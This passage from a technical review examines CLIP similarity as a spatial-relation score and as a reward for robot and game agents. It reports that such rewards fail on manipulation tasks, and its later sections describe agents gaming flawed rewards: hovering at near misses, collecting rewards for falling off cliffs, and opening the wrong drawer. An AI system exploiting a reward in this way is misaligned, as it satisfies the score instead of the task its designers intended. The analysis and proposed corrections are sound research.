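| SigLIP 2 (So400m) | 52.7 | 96.2 | 52.4 | 93.1 | 5.6 | 75.3 |

Left-right accuracy rose from 51–53% to 81–96% across all ten encoders. SigLIP 2 was no more accurate than CLIP with its native score, but it is clearly more accurate with the moment, which fits the extra training its developers gave the patch features.

The test suits the method because its labels come from the centres of the objects' boxes, and a moment estimates much the same thing. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou also excluded photographs with very small objects or several of the same kind. The average fell from 87.4% to 83.2% on those harder photographs, so the result does not depend on excluding them.

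On What'sUp, the moment averaged 82.6% on left and right, but it still reached about 66% when the program used object names from another photograph, so part of its success there doesn't depend on having the correct names. In these pictures, a small object always stands beside a chair or table, so the name of almost any small object may lead to the correct patches. Both names mattered in the COCO search, where leaving out either one lowered the average to about 75%.

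Mostajabdaveh and Zhou also used 47,000 pasted scenes to train networks that read the patch features directly. These networks scored 98–100% on new pasted scenes, but 29 of the 30 that received patch positions scored only 45–59% on What'sUp. Kang and colleagues' network transferred much better from drawn scenes to photographs, perhaps because it received only similarities and could not learn what the training pictures looked like.

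Adding the moment made ordinary caption search less accurate. For COCO captions in which a simple parser found a relation, the share of searches that ranked the right picture first fell from 29–53% to 19–30%, depending on the encoder. Most of the pictures searched don't contain the named objects, and for those pictures the moment is close to noise. A robot's frames nearly always contain the objects, so the first test is a better guide to how the moment would work for robot goals. Raising $\beta$ to four times its normal value improved that test's average from 87.4% to 91.0%, which suggests that a robot with a purely spatial goal could ignore the native score.

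### Compared with an object detector

A more direct approach is to find both objects and compare their positions. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou did this with OWLv2, a detector that accepts any object name and returns boxes with confidence scores. They took the most confident box for each name and checked which box's centre was further left. The detector scored 99.0% on What'sUp and 77.5% on VSR's cluttered scenes. With the strongest encoders, the moment scored 99.0% and 76.3%, but its scores on What'sUp with the other nine encoders ranged from 69.4% to 96.6%.

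The detector took 0.16 to 0.27 seconds per image on a graphics processor, while the moment adds less than a millisecond of scoring to the encoder's normal work. Scoring a million frames to train a simulated robot would take the detector about two to three days, but the delay hardly matters for a single check at the end of an attempt. The moment also lets a search engine store one short vector per picture in advance, though this doesn't help a robot that sees each frame once.

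The detector can also return no result when it does not find an object, whereas the moment always produces a number. This difference may matter more than speed on a table where the arm often blocks the view.

### On a robot's table

None of the three groups tested its repair on a robot. The four-patch strip shows where the moment could fail on one. The table uses invented figures, in which a clearly visible object has relevance 0.8 in its own patch and 0.2 in each of the others.

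| Scene | $m(\text{block})$ | $m(\text{bowl})$ | "Block left of bowl" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block far left, bowl far right | −0.1125 | +0.1125 | +0.225 |
| Arm hides the block, bowl far right | 0 | +0.1125 | +0.1125 |
| Blocks at both ends, bowl at 0.25 | 0 | +0.0375 | +0.0375 |
| Faint block (0.3) far left, bowl at −0.25 | −0.0188 | −0.0375 | −0.0188 |

With the block hidden, the score depends only on where the bowl is, and here it indicates success. When there are two blocks, the method averages their positions to a point in the middle, where there is no block. The method assumes one object of each kind, which Mostajabdaveh and Zhou name as a limitation. In the last row, the block is left of the bowl but the score is negative, because a weak match affects the score in the same way as a position nearer the centre. Cropping the image to centre the bowl would help, since the bowl's moment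 would then be about zero and the sign would depend on which side the block is on.

The score also keeps growing as the objects move apart. With the bowl on the far right, a block at −0.25 scores +0.15 and a block at −0.75 scores +0.225, so a robot that maximises the score would push the block to the edge of the picture. Giving a fixed reward whenever the score is positive avoids this, but removes the gradual increase that helps a robot learn.

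Someone also has to supply the relation in three parts, such as "block, left of, bowl". An engineer can type these in. When Mostajabdaveh and Zhou instead had a language model reword the queries and a simple parser extract the parts, the parser found a relation in only 37% of the left-right sentences, and average accuracy dropped from 87.4% to 62.8%. Left and right are always judged from the camera's viewpoint. The method has no rule for front and behind. It has none for "in" either, and from above, a block held over the bowl has almost the same position as a block inside it.

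The added term is zero for counts, grasps and drawers, because "three blocks", "the gripper is holding the block" and "the drawer is half open" contain none of the words "left", "right", "above" or "below". The native score is therefore unchanged, with all its weaknesses. One could try to track a drawer by the moment of its handle, but in the one-metre view a 2 cm opening shifts the handle by at most about a quarter of a ViT-B/16 patch, and Mostajabdaveh and Zhou did not test movements that small.

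## Manipulation experiments that use CLIP similarity as the goal score

In simulation, the native score was enough to train an agent to balance a pendulum, but not to train robot arms to push, stack or place objects. Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022) tested both kinds of task in *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*. For the goal "inverted pendulum", the score rose as a swinging pole approached upright from either side. An agent trained with the score as its only reward also learned to balance a double pendulum, which has two linked poles. Averaged over three runs, it did slightly better than an agent trained on a hand-written reward. Mahmoudieh and colleagues attribute the difference to chance and suspect that the hand-written reward, designed for exact positions, was poorly tuned for learning from images.

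For "yellow object close to a blue object", the score rose as the blue object approached the yellow one but fell in the frame where they were closest. When used as a reward, the score failed on all three manipulation tasks: pushing a blue puck up to a yellow one, stacking a yellow block on a red one, and placing a yellow block to the right of a red one. In slides for a talk on this work, Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell describe the plain score as good at telling nouns apart and bad at spatial relationships.

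### A humanoid trained from single sentences

The best results with the native score come from Rocamonde and colleagues, who trained a simulated humanoid to take up eight poses. They described each pose in one sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and kept the first wording they tried. One of the researchers then watched 100 attempts at each pose and counted an attempt as successful if the humanoid held the pose at least half the time.

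The humanoid succeeded in every attempt at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts, and never crossed its arms or stood on one leg. Standing on one leg may be physically impossible in this simulator because the humanoid's feet are round. Putting hands on hips and crossing arms both look much like ordinary standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP cannot detect such subtle differences. Changing the wording and the training settings brought no major improvement.

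"Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning" links its failures to known weaknesses of CLIP, such as limited spatial reasoning and trouble with unrealistic images. To test the effect of unrealistic images, the researchers changed how the simulator looked. With the original colours and camera, the humanoid knelt successfully in 36% of attempts. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a better camera position then raised it to 100%. None of the study's goals describes how two objects are arranged, so these successes don't conflict with the failures on pucks and blocks.

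For the three difficult poses, small corrections with a neutral sentence made little difference, and larger ones made the results worse. The choice of neutral sentence may be part of the reason. For crossed arms, the goal was "a humanoid robot standing up, with its arms crossed" and the neutral sentence was "a humanoid robot". The goal adds standing up as well as crossed arms, so a humanoid that only stands could already score well. A neutral sentence that mentioned standing would isolate the arms better, but it would help only if crossing the arms moves CLIP's image embedding in a matching direction.

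The size of the encoder mattered a great deal. The largest of four CLIP-type models trained the humanoid to kneel in 100% of attempts, while the other three all scored 0%. To compare the rewards without training an agent each time, Rocamonde and colleagues also labelled frames as kneeling or not and computed

$$
D=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{1-\rho},\qquad
\rho=\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\frac{\bar s_{\text{goal}}-\bar s_{\text{other}}}{\sigma}
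$$

Here $p$ is the share of frames that show the goal, $\bar s_{\text{goal}}$ and $\bar s_{\text{other}}$ are the average scores of those frames and of the rest, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all the scores. The correlation $\rho$ is 1 and the distance $D$ is 0 if the score separates the two groups perfectly. If half of the frames show the goal and the averages are one standard deviation apart, both $\rho$ and $D$ are 0.5.

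This distance shrank steadily as the models grew, but the success rate jumped from 0% to 100% between the second-largest model and the largest. A modest improvement in the score can therefore determine whether training works. Mahmoudieh and colleagues used a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, the smallest type in this comparison, so a larger model might have done better on their tasks. However, spatial accuracy did not improve with model size in the tests of 32 OpenCLIP models described earlier.

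### Doors and knobs in a simulated kitchen

The kitchen experiments of Cui and colleagues, described earlier, are closer to everyday manipulation. The finished task was identified 90.8% of the time with goal pictures from the same scene and 9.8% of the time with sentences. The percentages for individual tasks show where sentences failed.

| Task | Random selection | Sentence | Internet pictures | Same-scene pictures |
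|---|---|---|---|---|
| First burner knob | 10.9 | 0 | 17.7 | 98 |
| Second burner knob | 4.9 | 0 | 13.3 | 100 |
| Microwave | 8.0 | 1 | 92.0 | 94 |
| Sliding door | 33.4 | 4 | 80.3 | 62 |
| Left hinged door | 5.7 | 8 | 77.0 | 91 |
| Right hinged door | 5.3 | 46 | 83.7 | 100 |

Most of the sentences' average comes from one task, which involves a hinged door. On the other five tasks, the sentences averaged 2.6%, compared with 12.6% for random selection, so the score tended to rank unfinished states above finished ones.

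The knobs are the smallest objects in the table, and a picture from the same scene was enough to find the frames where they had been turned. CLIP's image embedding therefore seems to register even this small change, although the arm's position may have helped if it was visible in the goal picture. Internet pictures worked well for doors and the microwave but poorly for knobs, perhaps because a knob on another stove looks different and takes up little of the image.

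These results come from the difference score introduced earlier, the cosine between the change in the camera image and the change from the starting state to the goal. Subtracting the starting image removes the walls and the worktop but leaves everything that has moved, including the arm. Suppose that opening the door moves the image embedding by 0.1 in the direction of the goal, and that moving the arm shifts it by 0.3 at right angles to that. The score is then

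$$
\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{0.1^2+0.3^2}}\approx0.32
$$

If the arm returns to its starting position, the score rises to 1 even though the door hasn't moved. Cui and colleagues found that the score was sensitive to the arm blocking the view, and say it is often necessary to remove the arm from the picture.

The cosine also ignores the size of the change. If opening a door one-third of the way moves the embedding by only 0.03 in the same direction, and nothing else moves, it also scores 1. The method is therefore better at recognising what kind of change has happened than at measuring how far it has gone.

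For a sentence goal, the dot product of the two changes is closely related to the door test of Kawaharazuka and colleagues. Multiplying it out gives

$$
\mathbf{x}_{\text{now}}\cdot\left(\mathbf{y}_{\text{goal}}-\mathbf{y}_{\text{start}}\right)-\text{a constant}
$$

which is the score for an "open" caption minus the score for a "closed" one. That comparison classified most ordinary doors in real photographs correctly but was no better than guessing for a microwave. The rendered kitchen and the moving arm may explain why sentences did so much worse here, but neither study tested this.

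Mixing the recordings from all the tasks made the search harder, because a correct match now also required the right appliance. The search then found correct frames 77.3% of the time with same-scene pictures, 37.0% with internet pictures, and never with sentences.

Cui and colleagues also used the score as a reward for a robot that learned from existing recordings without trying new actions. With internet pictures as goals, it earned 90.8% of an expert's total reward, compared with 80.7% for a robot that only imitated the recordings. (The identical 90.8% for selecting frames is an unrelated measurement.) The recordings averaged 81.2%, so the score helped the robot improve on the data it learned from. The result applies to selected goal pictures with high similarity scores, and the experiment did not include sentence goals.

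CLIP did much worse on real videos. Cui and colleagues took hand-held clips of people opening things and again used pictures as goals. They compared CLIP with ResNet-50, trained on labelled photographs, and MoCo, trained on photographs without labels or captions. The table shows the percentage of the top 25 frames that met the goal.

| Image encoder | Drawers only | Average over seven kinds of object | All seven kinds mixed |
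|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 46 | 47.1 | 6.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 99 | 89.7 | 49.1 |
| MoCo | 94 | 89.6 | 54.7 |

CLIP was only marginally better than random selection, though it had been the best of the three encoders in the simulated kitchen. This may be partly because the background shifts between frames in a hand-held video, so subtracting the first frame no longer removes it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the other two encoders were tested on the same clips. So CLIP isn't necessarily the best encoder for picture goals, even where a picture works much better than a sentence.

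For goals defined by position, which their method doesn't suit, Cui and colleagues suggest adding a separate module that locates the objects.

### Rewarding any departure from the start

In *Reward-Zero*, Zhang and colleagues also use the first frame, but they subtract the current frame's similarity to it:

$$
\Phi=0.7\,\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}_{\text{goal}}-0.3\,\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{x}_{\text{start}}
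$$

In the first frame, $\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{x}_{\text{start}}$ is exactly 1. The change in the score since then is

$$
\Phi-\Phi_{\text{start}}=0.7\left(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}_{\text{start}}\right)\cdot\mathbf{y}_{\text{goal}}+0.3\left(1-\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{x}_{\text{start}}\right)
$$

The second term can never be negative, so any visible change adds to the score, whether or not it brings the goal closer. If the arm only moves across the view and lowers the similarity to the first frame to 0.95, the second term adds 0.015, as much as a rise of about 0.021 in the similarity to the goal sentence would add.

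In all six of Zhang and colleagues' test episodes, the score was higher in the last frame than in the first, but the penalty alone pushes it in that direction. They don't report the same test without the penalty, so it is unclear how much the goal sentence contributed.

The score rose from each stage to the next in only two of the six episodes. Zhang and colleagues say it rose reliably for opening a drawer and for a four-legged robot walking to a target. Those tasks account for three episodes, so in at least one of those episodes the score must not have risen at every step. The scores varied less for stacking cubes and inserting a peg, where the objects cover only a few pixels. The peg is about 2 cm, or 7 pixels in CLIP's input, and fits inside a single patch.

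The training results provide little evidence about manipulation, because the only task Zhang and colleagues identify in their learning curves is the walking robot. It learned faster and succeeded more often when they added the CLIP score to a hand-crafted reward. Their formula also includes a bonus meant to switch on near completion, when $\Phi$ approaches 0.7. *Integrating Symbolic Planning and Continuous Control via Multi-Modal Goal Embeddings* (Hamm, 2026) used the same CLIP model and measured a cosine of only about 0.32 between simulated goal scenes and their own descriptions. With that value and a similarity of 0.95 to the first frame, $\Phi$ is about −0.06, and the bonus is about 0.05% of its full size. The bonus would hardly ever take effect unless the scores were rescaled first.

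### Large changes and small ones

The table compares the text-goal results by how much of the picture changes.

| Goal | What changes | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced double pendulum | Angle of the main object | Trained successfully | Mahmoudieh and colleagues |
| Kneeling or doing the splits | Whole body | 100% success | Rocamonde and colleagues |
| Hands on hips | Arms | 64% success | Rocamonde and colleagues |
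| Crossed arms | Arms | 0% success | Rocamonde and colleagues |
| Drawer fully open | Large part of the cabinet | Score higher at the end than at the start | Zhang and colleagues |
| Microwave open | Door | 1% correct frames; 8% by chance | Cui and colleagues |
| Burner knob turned | Small part of the stove | 0% correct frames; 5–11% by chance | Cui and colleagues |
| Peg inserted | About 7 pixels | Small changes in score | Zhang and colleagues |
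| One block right of another | Position of a block | Training failed | Mahmoudieh and colleagues |

A large visible change helps but doesn't guarantee a useful score. An open microwave looks different from a closed one, and similarity to internet pictures identified it well, but similarity to the sentence did worse than chance. Even for kneeling, which is easy to see, successful training depended on realistic images and a large encoder.

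### A reward model trained on generated captions

Mahmoudieh and colleagues did solve their three manipulation tasks, by training a new reward model on captions that a program wrote. They first collected images of the robot moving at random, with the objects in random positions. CLIP can recognise a red block, so they used it to find the block in each image with a method called Grad-CAM, which estimates which parts of an image raise a given score. For the similarity $s$ between an image and "red block", it computes

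$$
w_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad
H_{ij}=\max\left(0,\sum_k w_kA^k_{ij}\right)
$$

Here $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of feature $k$ at position $(i,j)$ in the last convolutional layer, and $Z$ is the number of positions. A feature gets a large weight $w_k$ if increasing it would raise the similarity. The method takes the brightest point in the heat map $H$ as the block's location. Mask R-CNN, a standard object detector, had failed to detect any of the blocks without further training.

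The program then turned the locations into captions using simple rules:

| Caption | Rule |
|---|---|
| A on the left of B | A is further left in the front camera's image |
| A on top of B | A is slightly higher than B and almost level with it from left to right |
| A in front of B | A is further forward in a side camera's image |
| A close to B | The two are less than a set distance apart in a tilted camera's image |
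| A inside of B | As above, with a much smaller distance |

Mahmoudieh and colleagues trained a model with the same design and type of loss as CLIP on these images and captions. They then compared the camera image with the goal sentence and with other sentences describing wrong outcomes. The robot received a reward of 1 if the goal sentence scored highest and 0 otherwise. As in the door test, comparing sentences cancels the part of the score that depends only on the image.

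The robot learned all three tasks about as well with this reward as with one computed from the objects' true positions or one from a classifier trained on pictures of the completed task. The evidence is learning curves averaged over three runs per task, all in simulation with movements restricted to a plane.

This worked better than retraining CLIP on general photographs, which gave weak results. The difference fits the earlier suggestion that such training works better in a single workspace, where a few objects recur and a batch often contains both a caption and its reverse. The model also has to work only for the cameras and objects it was trained on.

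Rocamonde and colleagues object that the approach relies on a dataset carefully crafted for a particular robotics task. The program writes the captions automatically, but the user must know in advance which objects the goals will mention, and several of the rules need an extra camera. The labels can also be wrong. A block held between the camera and a bowl appears at almost the same place in the image as a block inside the bowl, so the rule for "inside of" could wrongly label it as inside and train the model on that error. None of the three training tasks used that rule.

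Each object is reduced to a single point, so the captions also can't describe whether a door is closed or which way a block is turned. Mahmoudieh and colleagues left both cases to future work.

They then used the new reward to train robots on 18 tasks with red, green and yellow blocks, and trained a single policy (the network that chooses the robot's actions) to imitate those robots. The policy also received CLIP's embedding of the goal sentence. On 18 new tasks that included a blue block, the blocks were in the right arrangement for an average of 22.4 out of 100 time steps, compared with 14.8 for a policy that received no goal. The text embedding therefore helped to specify new tasks, even though CLIP's own similarity score had failed as a reward.

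### Learning what a goal embedding means

Hamm, in a master's thesis, gave CLIP embeddings to a simulated robot arm as goals and let a separate network learn how to use them. The tasks involved opening or closing a drawer, moving a block and pushing a larger object, alone or in combination. CLIP's own weights stayed fixed in the main experiments. A small network, the critic, rated each possible action by

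$$
f(s,a,g)=\boldsymbol{\phi}(s,a)\cdot\boldsymbol{\psi}(g)
$$

where $s$ is the current camera image, $a$ the action and $g$ the goal, with both $s$ and $g$ represented by CLIP embeddings. The critic learned to give high values to goals that the robot reached later in the same recording and low values to goals from other recordings. Ideally, $f$ becomes the logarithm of how likely the robot is to reach the goal after that action, relative to how common the goal is overall. The raw cosine between the camera image and the goal sentence is never used as a reward.

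CLIP's cosine similarity would have been a poor reward here, because when Hamm used it to match rendered goal scenes with their own descriptions, it did no better than chance. Policies trained with sentence goals, which were given one sentence for each step of the task, still completed about 58% of the test tasks. An earlier method that used goal pictures directly completed about 76%.

The sentences were therefore different enough for the critic to tell the goals apart. But the critic could learn from the robot's recordings which sentence went with which scene, so this doesn't show that CLIP matched them correctly. When the robot received its goals in similar steps, but as a list of facts such as whether the drawer was closed, it reached 52% without any text encoder.

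Policies that hadn't been trained on sentences did much worse with sentence goals than with image goals. Two policies trained with CLIP's image embeddings as goals succeeded in 76% and 70% of attempts. When Hamm replaced the images with sentences, without further training, success fell to 25% and 34%. Text and image embeddings of the same goal were similar enough for some attempts to succeed, but far from interchangeable.

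Results also varied by task. With sentence goals, the two selected policies always completed the drawer task, but they completed only 30% and 40% of attempts at moving a block, and 10% and 20% of attempts at pushing an object and then operating the drawer. These figures are uncertain because each task had only ten attempts and success often changed sharply between saved versions of the same policy. Hamm reports the best version, so the results look somewhat better than a typical version's would.

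Hamm also retrained CLIP's image encoder on the simulated scenes. The share of images matched to the right sentence in a batch of 128 rose from 1–2% to 14%, but the best policy's success rate fell from 58% to 42%. Better image-text matching therefore doesn't necessarily improve control. Many images in the batch had the same description, so the training loss counted some correct matches as wrong.

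The wording of the goals affected how distinct their embeddings were. Across 324 ways of phrasing them, listing what was not true, for example that the block was not in the drawer, was the most harmful choice. Such phrases appeared in almost every goal and made the goals' embeddings more alike.

A high value from the critic still doesn't establish that the robot has finished. Hamm's experiments used exact positions from the simulator to determine this, but even checks based on these positions sometimes disagreed. In five of the 50 attempts examined in detail, the program that checked the symbolic goal ended the attempt as complete, but the simulator's stricter distance test counted it as a failure.

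## How scoring errors change what a robot learns

Reinforcement learning makes the actions from higher-scoring attempts more likely. If a block held just above a bowl scores almost as well as one inside it, training barely favours finishing the task. This may partly explain why robot arms trained with CLIP's native score failed to learn to push, stack and place objects.

### A margin of 0.002

Suppose, as an illustration, that a successful frame scores 0.270 and a near miss scores 0.268. Changes in arm pose and lighting add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each frame. The noise in the difference between two frames then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\times0.01$, and the successful frame scores higher with probability

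$$
\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.270-0.268}{\sqrt2\times0.01}\right)\approx\Phi(0.14)\approx0.56
$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Comparing single frames is therefore only slightly better than tossing a coin. If the noise were independent from frame to frame, averaging about 135 frames of each state would give the right order 95% of the time.

A robot in training controls its own arm, so it can learn to exploit score variation that would look like noise in a test. If one pose happens to raise the score by 0.01, adopting that pose raises the score five times as much as turning the near miss into a success.

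### Why hovering can pay better than finishing

Suppose the scores have no noise, and an attempt lasts up to 100 steps but ends as soon as the robot succeeds. Hovering at the near miss for all 100 steps earns $100\times0.268=26.8$. Succeeding at step 50 earns at most $50\times0.270=13.5$, so training favours hovering.

A better encoder might not solve this. If success scored a perfect 1 and the near miss still scored 0.268, succeeding at step 50 would earn about 14.1, still less than hovering. Learning algorithms usually give later rewards less weight, but at a typical factor of 0.99 per step, hovering in the original example still earns 17.0 and succeeding earns 10.7. Without this discounting, if the attempt continues after success, a robot that succeeds halfway through and stays there earns 26.9, only slightly more than it would by hovering.

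Subtracting 0.270 from every score also makes succeeding score higher than hovering. Hovering now totals −0.2, and succeeding at step 50 totals about −0.1. The best behaviour changes even though the ranking of individual frames stays the same. A single cosine has no fixed meaning, so an engineer can't work out from the encoder which constant to subtract. With negative rewards, the robot could also learn to end the attempt early in other ways, such as knocking the block off the table.

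*ARM-FM* gives two conditions that rule out hovering. No repeatable loop of behaviour may earn a positive total, and the final reward must be larger than the total the robot could collect without finishing. Its own rewards meet the first condition by subtracting the reward for a step when that step is undone. In one puzzle, picking up a key adds 0.2 and losing it subtracts 0.2. Using the raw cosine as the reward at every step breaks both conditions.

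Judges that generate text can create the same incentive. In one example from *RoboReward* (2026), such a model gave the maximum score to a robot that was still holding a toy above the towel.

### False rewards and missing rewards

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, studied these errors in three games: Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari platform game; Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft; and a MiniGrid task in which the agent visits objects in a set order. They fine-tuned CLIP on recordings of expert play with matching instructions. One version of the reward compared the instruction with the latest frame, and another with a stretch of recent play.

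One study first altered matching pairs of recordings and instructions so that they no longer matched. It ran the frames backwards, or changed "do" in the instruction to "do not". It also joined two recordings and their two instructions, then swapped the order of only the recordings or only the instructions, or removed one recording or one instruction. The altered pairs still received high cosine scores, even though the fine-tuning had included similar pairs as hard negatives. A reversed recording of a drawer opening shows it closing, so a high score for that recording would reward a robot for doing the opposite of its goal.

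During training, the agent in Montezuma's Revenge collected rewards for falling off cliffs. To find out how much such false positives matter, Huang and colleagues replaced CLIP with artificial rewards computed from the agent's true position. The agent had to leave a set of three rooms through a particular door. Most versions also included a curiosity bonus, which rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states.

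| Rewards besides the game's own | Reached the door (%) | Area under the learning curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – |
| Correct instruction rewards | 100 | 0.287 |
| Curiosity | 100 | 0.550 |
| Curiosity and correct instruction rewards | 100 | 0.608 |
| Curiosity and small rewards for getting near each target | 73.3 | 0.183 |
| Curiosity and instruction rewards in any order | 16.7 | 0.051 |

An agent given small rewards near each target, which resemble rewards for near misses, learned much more slowly than one driven by curiosity alone. Rewards that ignored the order of the instructions were even worse, because the agent kept walking towards the final door without the key. Huang and colleagues treat curiosity alone as a case in which every instruction reward is missing, and conclude that false positives do more harm than false negatives.

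That conclusion depends on the curiosity bonus, which gave the agent another way to learn when the instruction rewards were missing. Without the bonus, the agent never reached the door when those rewards were missing and always reached it when they were correct. A robot whose only reward is CLIP's score has no other way to learn, so failing to reward success could be just as damaging.

In a separate test, Huang and colleagues either removed a given percentage of correct rewards or added small false ones at the same percentage of locations. The false rewards did more harm, but the two amounts of error aren't really comparable. There is still good reason to expect false rewards to be more harmful, because training draws the agent back to any state where the reward is too high. Huang and colleagues also give a related mathematical argument, but it concerns an upper limit on the loss in performance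 rather than the loss itself.

### Paying only once

Their correction, BiMI, pays at most once for each instruction, and only when the score passes a threshold:

$$
r=\max\left(\mathbf{1}[s\ge\hat q]-p,\;0\right)
$$

Here $s$ is the similarity score, and $\mathbf{1}[s\ge\hat q]$ is 1 if $s$ reaches the threshold $\hat q$ and 0 otherwise. Huang and colleagues choose $\hat q$ so that about 90% of correctly matched examples should reach it. The penalty $p$ is the share of time steps in the previous round of training at which the score reached the threshold, so an instruction that seems to be fulfilled all the time yields little reward.

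The table gives each agent's performance score, which combines the success rates on the individual steps of each game. Higher scores are better, but the scales differ between games. The CLIP rows use the version that sees only the latest frame, and every agent also received the game's own reward.

| Added reward | Montezuma's Revenge | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
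| CLIP | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| CLIP, paid once above the threshold | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| CLIP with full correction | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Curiosity | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Curiosity and corrected CLIP | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

In all three games, the agent did worse with the uncorrected CLIP reward than with no added reward. Correcting the reward tripled the MiniGrid score, although curiosity alone still did better. In Montezuma's Revenge, combining the corrected reward with curiosity clearly beat using either alone. In Crafter, the penalty for frequent rewards hurt performance because the agent has to repeat some actions, such as drinking, to survive. Part of the loss there came from the fixed list of instructions, which had none for responding to a zombie attack, rather than from CLIP's errors.

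Accuracy on recorded examples predicted these results poorly. In Crafter, 98% of the held-out pairs that this version accepted were correct, but those pairs came from expert recordings, and a beginner gets into situations that experts never do.

In the block example, giving the reward only once would limit the gain from hovering but wouldn't make the score any better at recognising success. A threshold that passes 90% of successful frames, about 0.257, would also pass 86% of near-miss frames. A stricter threshold wouldn't help, because at 0.291 only 1% of near-miss frames and 1.7% of successful frames would pass.

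### CLIP as a reward in MiniGrid

*ARM-FM* tested a CLIP reward, using the ordinary encoder without fine-tuning, and it led to no progress on any of three MiniGrid tasks. The tasks involved finding keys and opening doors, in one case after moving a ball out of the way. The experiment used the two-sentence correction of Rocamonde and colleagues, but replaced their neutral sentence with a description of failure, which included the statement that the agent "has not picked up any key, and has not opened any door". To an encoder with bag-of-words behaviour, that resembles a sentence about picking up keys and opening doors, so the correction may have removed part of the useful signal.

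*ARM-FM* suggests weak spatial reasoning and MiniGrid's abstract images as possible causes. Huang and colleagues had tried to reduce the problem with abstract images by fine-tuning CLIP on 80,000 MiniGrid examples, but about 30% of the held-out pairs that their single-frame version accepted were wrong.

The goals were also hard to judge from a single picture. One was that the agent had picked up both keys, which happens well before the final frame. On the two harder tasks, agents with no CLIP reward, including one with a curiosity bonus, made no progress either, so the results there show that CLIP didn't help but not that it did harm. These results are weak evidence about how well CLIP would score camera images of a real drawer.

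### Opening the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a more direct test on manipulation. It trained a simulated arm to open the middle one of several drawers, using rewards from Robometer, a model that scores frames from a robot's attempt against an instruction. Robometer builds on a larger vision-language model rather than a contrastive encoder, but errors in any score would affect training in the same way.

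At first, the arm opened the requested middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1%, it failed at the task and opened the upper drawer. After training on Robometer's score, successes rose by 10.2 percentage points and these wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9. Training on the simulator's measure of completion raised successes by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

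The reason is that training compares each attempt with all the others, and most early attempts achieve nothing. Luo and colleagues describe this with a standard formula for training that also penalises departures from the original behaviour:

$$
p_{\text{after}}(c)\;\propto\;p_{\text{before}}(c)\;\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta}\mid c\right]
$$

Here $p(c)$ is the share of attempts with outcome $c$, and $r$ is the reward. A smaller $\beta$ weakens the penalty and so allows a larger change. The average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures. As a rough illustration, if every attempt receives its group's average reward and $\beta$ is 0.5, successes rise from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, while the share of attempts that did nothing useful falls.

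Near misses therefore become more common if they score above the average of the attempts they can replace, even when success scores higher. In the block example, near misses scoring 0.268 would become more common if most early attempts scored around 0.20.

The usual checks can miss this. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but it outscored a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, close to the 56% in the invented example. The success rate also rose during training, so an engineer who watched only that number would have seen nothing wrong.

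Luo and colleagues then ran the trained policies on a real arm, with 120 attempts for each reward. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training on Robometer's score, compared with 10.0% after training on true completion. In a smaller set of 20 simulated runs, they also used LIV as a reward, whose score is the cosine similarity between image and text embeddings. Training increased wrong-object failures in 11 of the 20 runs, including some with each reward.

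They suggest recording a few hundred attempts by the untrained policy, labeling the outcomes, and comparing the average scores for each outcome before training begins. This test predicted the direction of the effect in all nine of their main studies, though they made two of those predictions after training. They also found a fix for simulators. After each attempt, the program returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, renders the frames again and scores those. This almost eliminated the increase in wrong-drawer failures, but it would not help with a near miss involving the right object, such as a block held above the bowl.

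### Sole reward, extra reward or final check

The harm a blind spot does depends on how the score is used. The table continues the invented example, assuming a score of 0.200 at the start of the attempt and no noise.

| How the robot is paid | Hovering for 100 steps | Succeeding at step 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Score at every step | 26.8 | 13.5 |
| Score at every step, plus 1 for true success | 26.8 | 14.5 |
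| Change in score | 0.068 | 0.070 |
| Change in score, plus 1 for true success | 0.068 | 1.070 |

The score does the most harm when it is the only reward, because no other signal can correct it. Rewarding the robot for changes in the score removes what it gains by waiting, but finishing the task still earns only 0.002 more than almost finishing it.

A true success signal helps only if its reward outweighs what the robot can collect elsewhere. The bonus for success would have to exceed 13.3 if the robot is rewarded with the score at every step, but a bonus of 1 is more than enough if it is rewarded for changes in score. In that second case, a blind spot would mainly slow learning. A simulator or a sensor on the drawer could provide the success signal, and a robot that has one needs CLIP only for guidance along the way.

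*ARM-FM* added rewards for intermediate steps to a true success reward in Meta-World, using code rather than CLIP to detect the steps. Success rates rose on most tasks. But with the initial reward values, the arm could get stuck grasping an object without moving it to the target, until a person rescaled the values. Noisy cosine scores from CLIP can probably cause the same problem, since it occurred even with exact step detection.

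Luo and colleagues tried something similar with a learned score, multiplying Robometer's output by that of a small classifier trained on 384 attempts labelled by the simulator. Training on the product raised a policy's success rate from 23.0% to 38.5%, compared with 31.4% for Robometer alone. This is only indirect evidence for adding a true success signal, because the classifier learned from true outcomes but is not itself such a signal.

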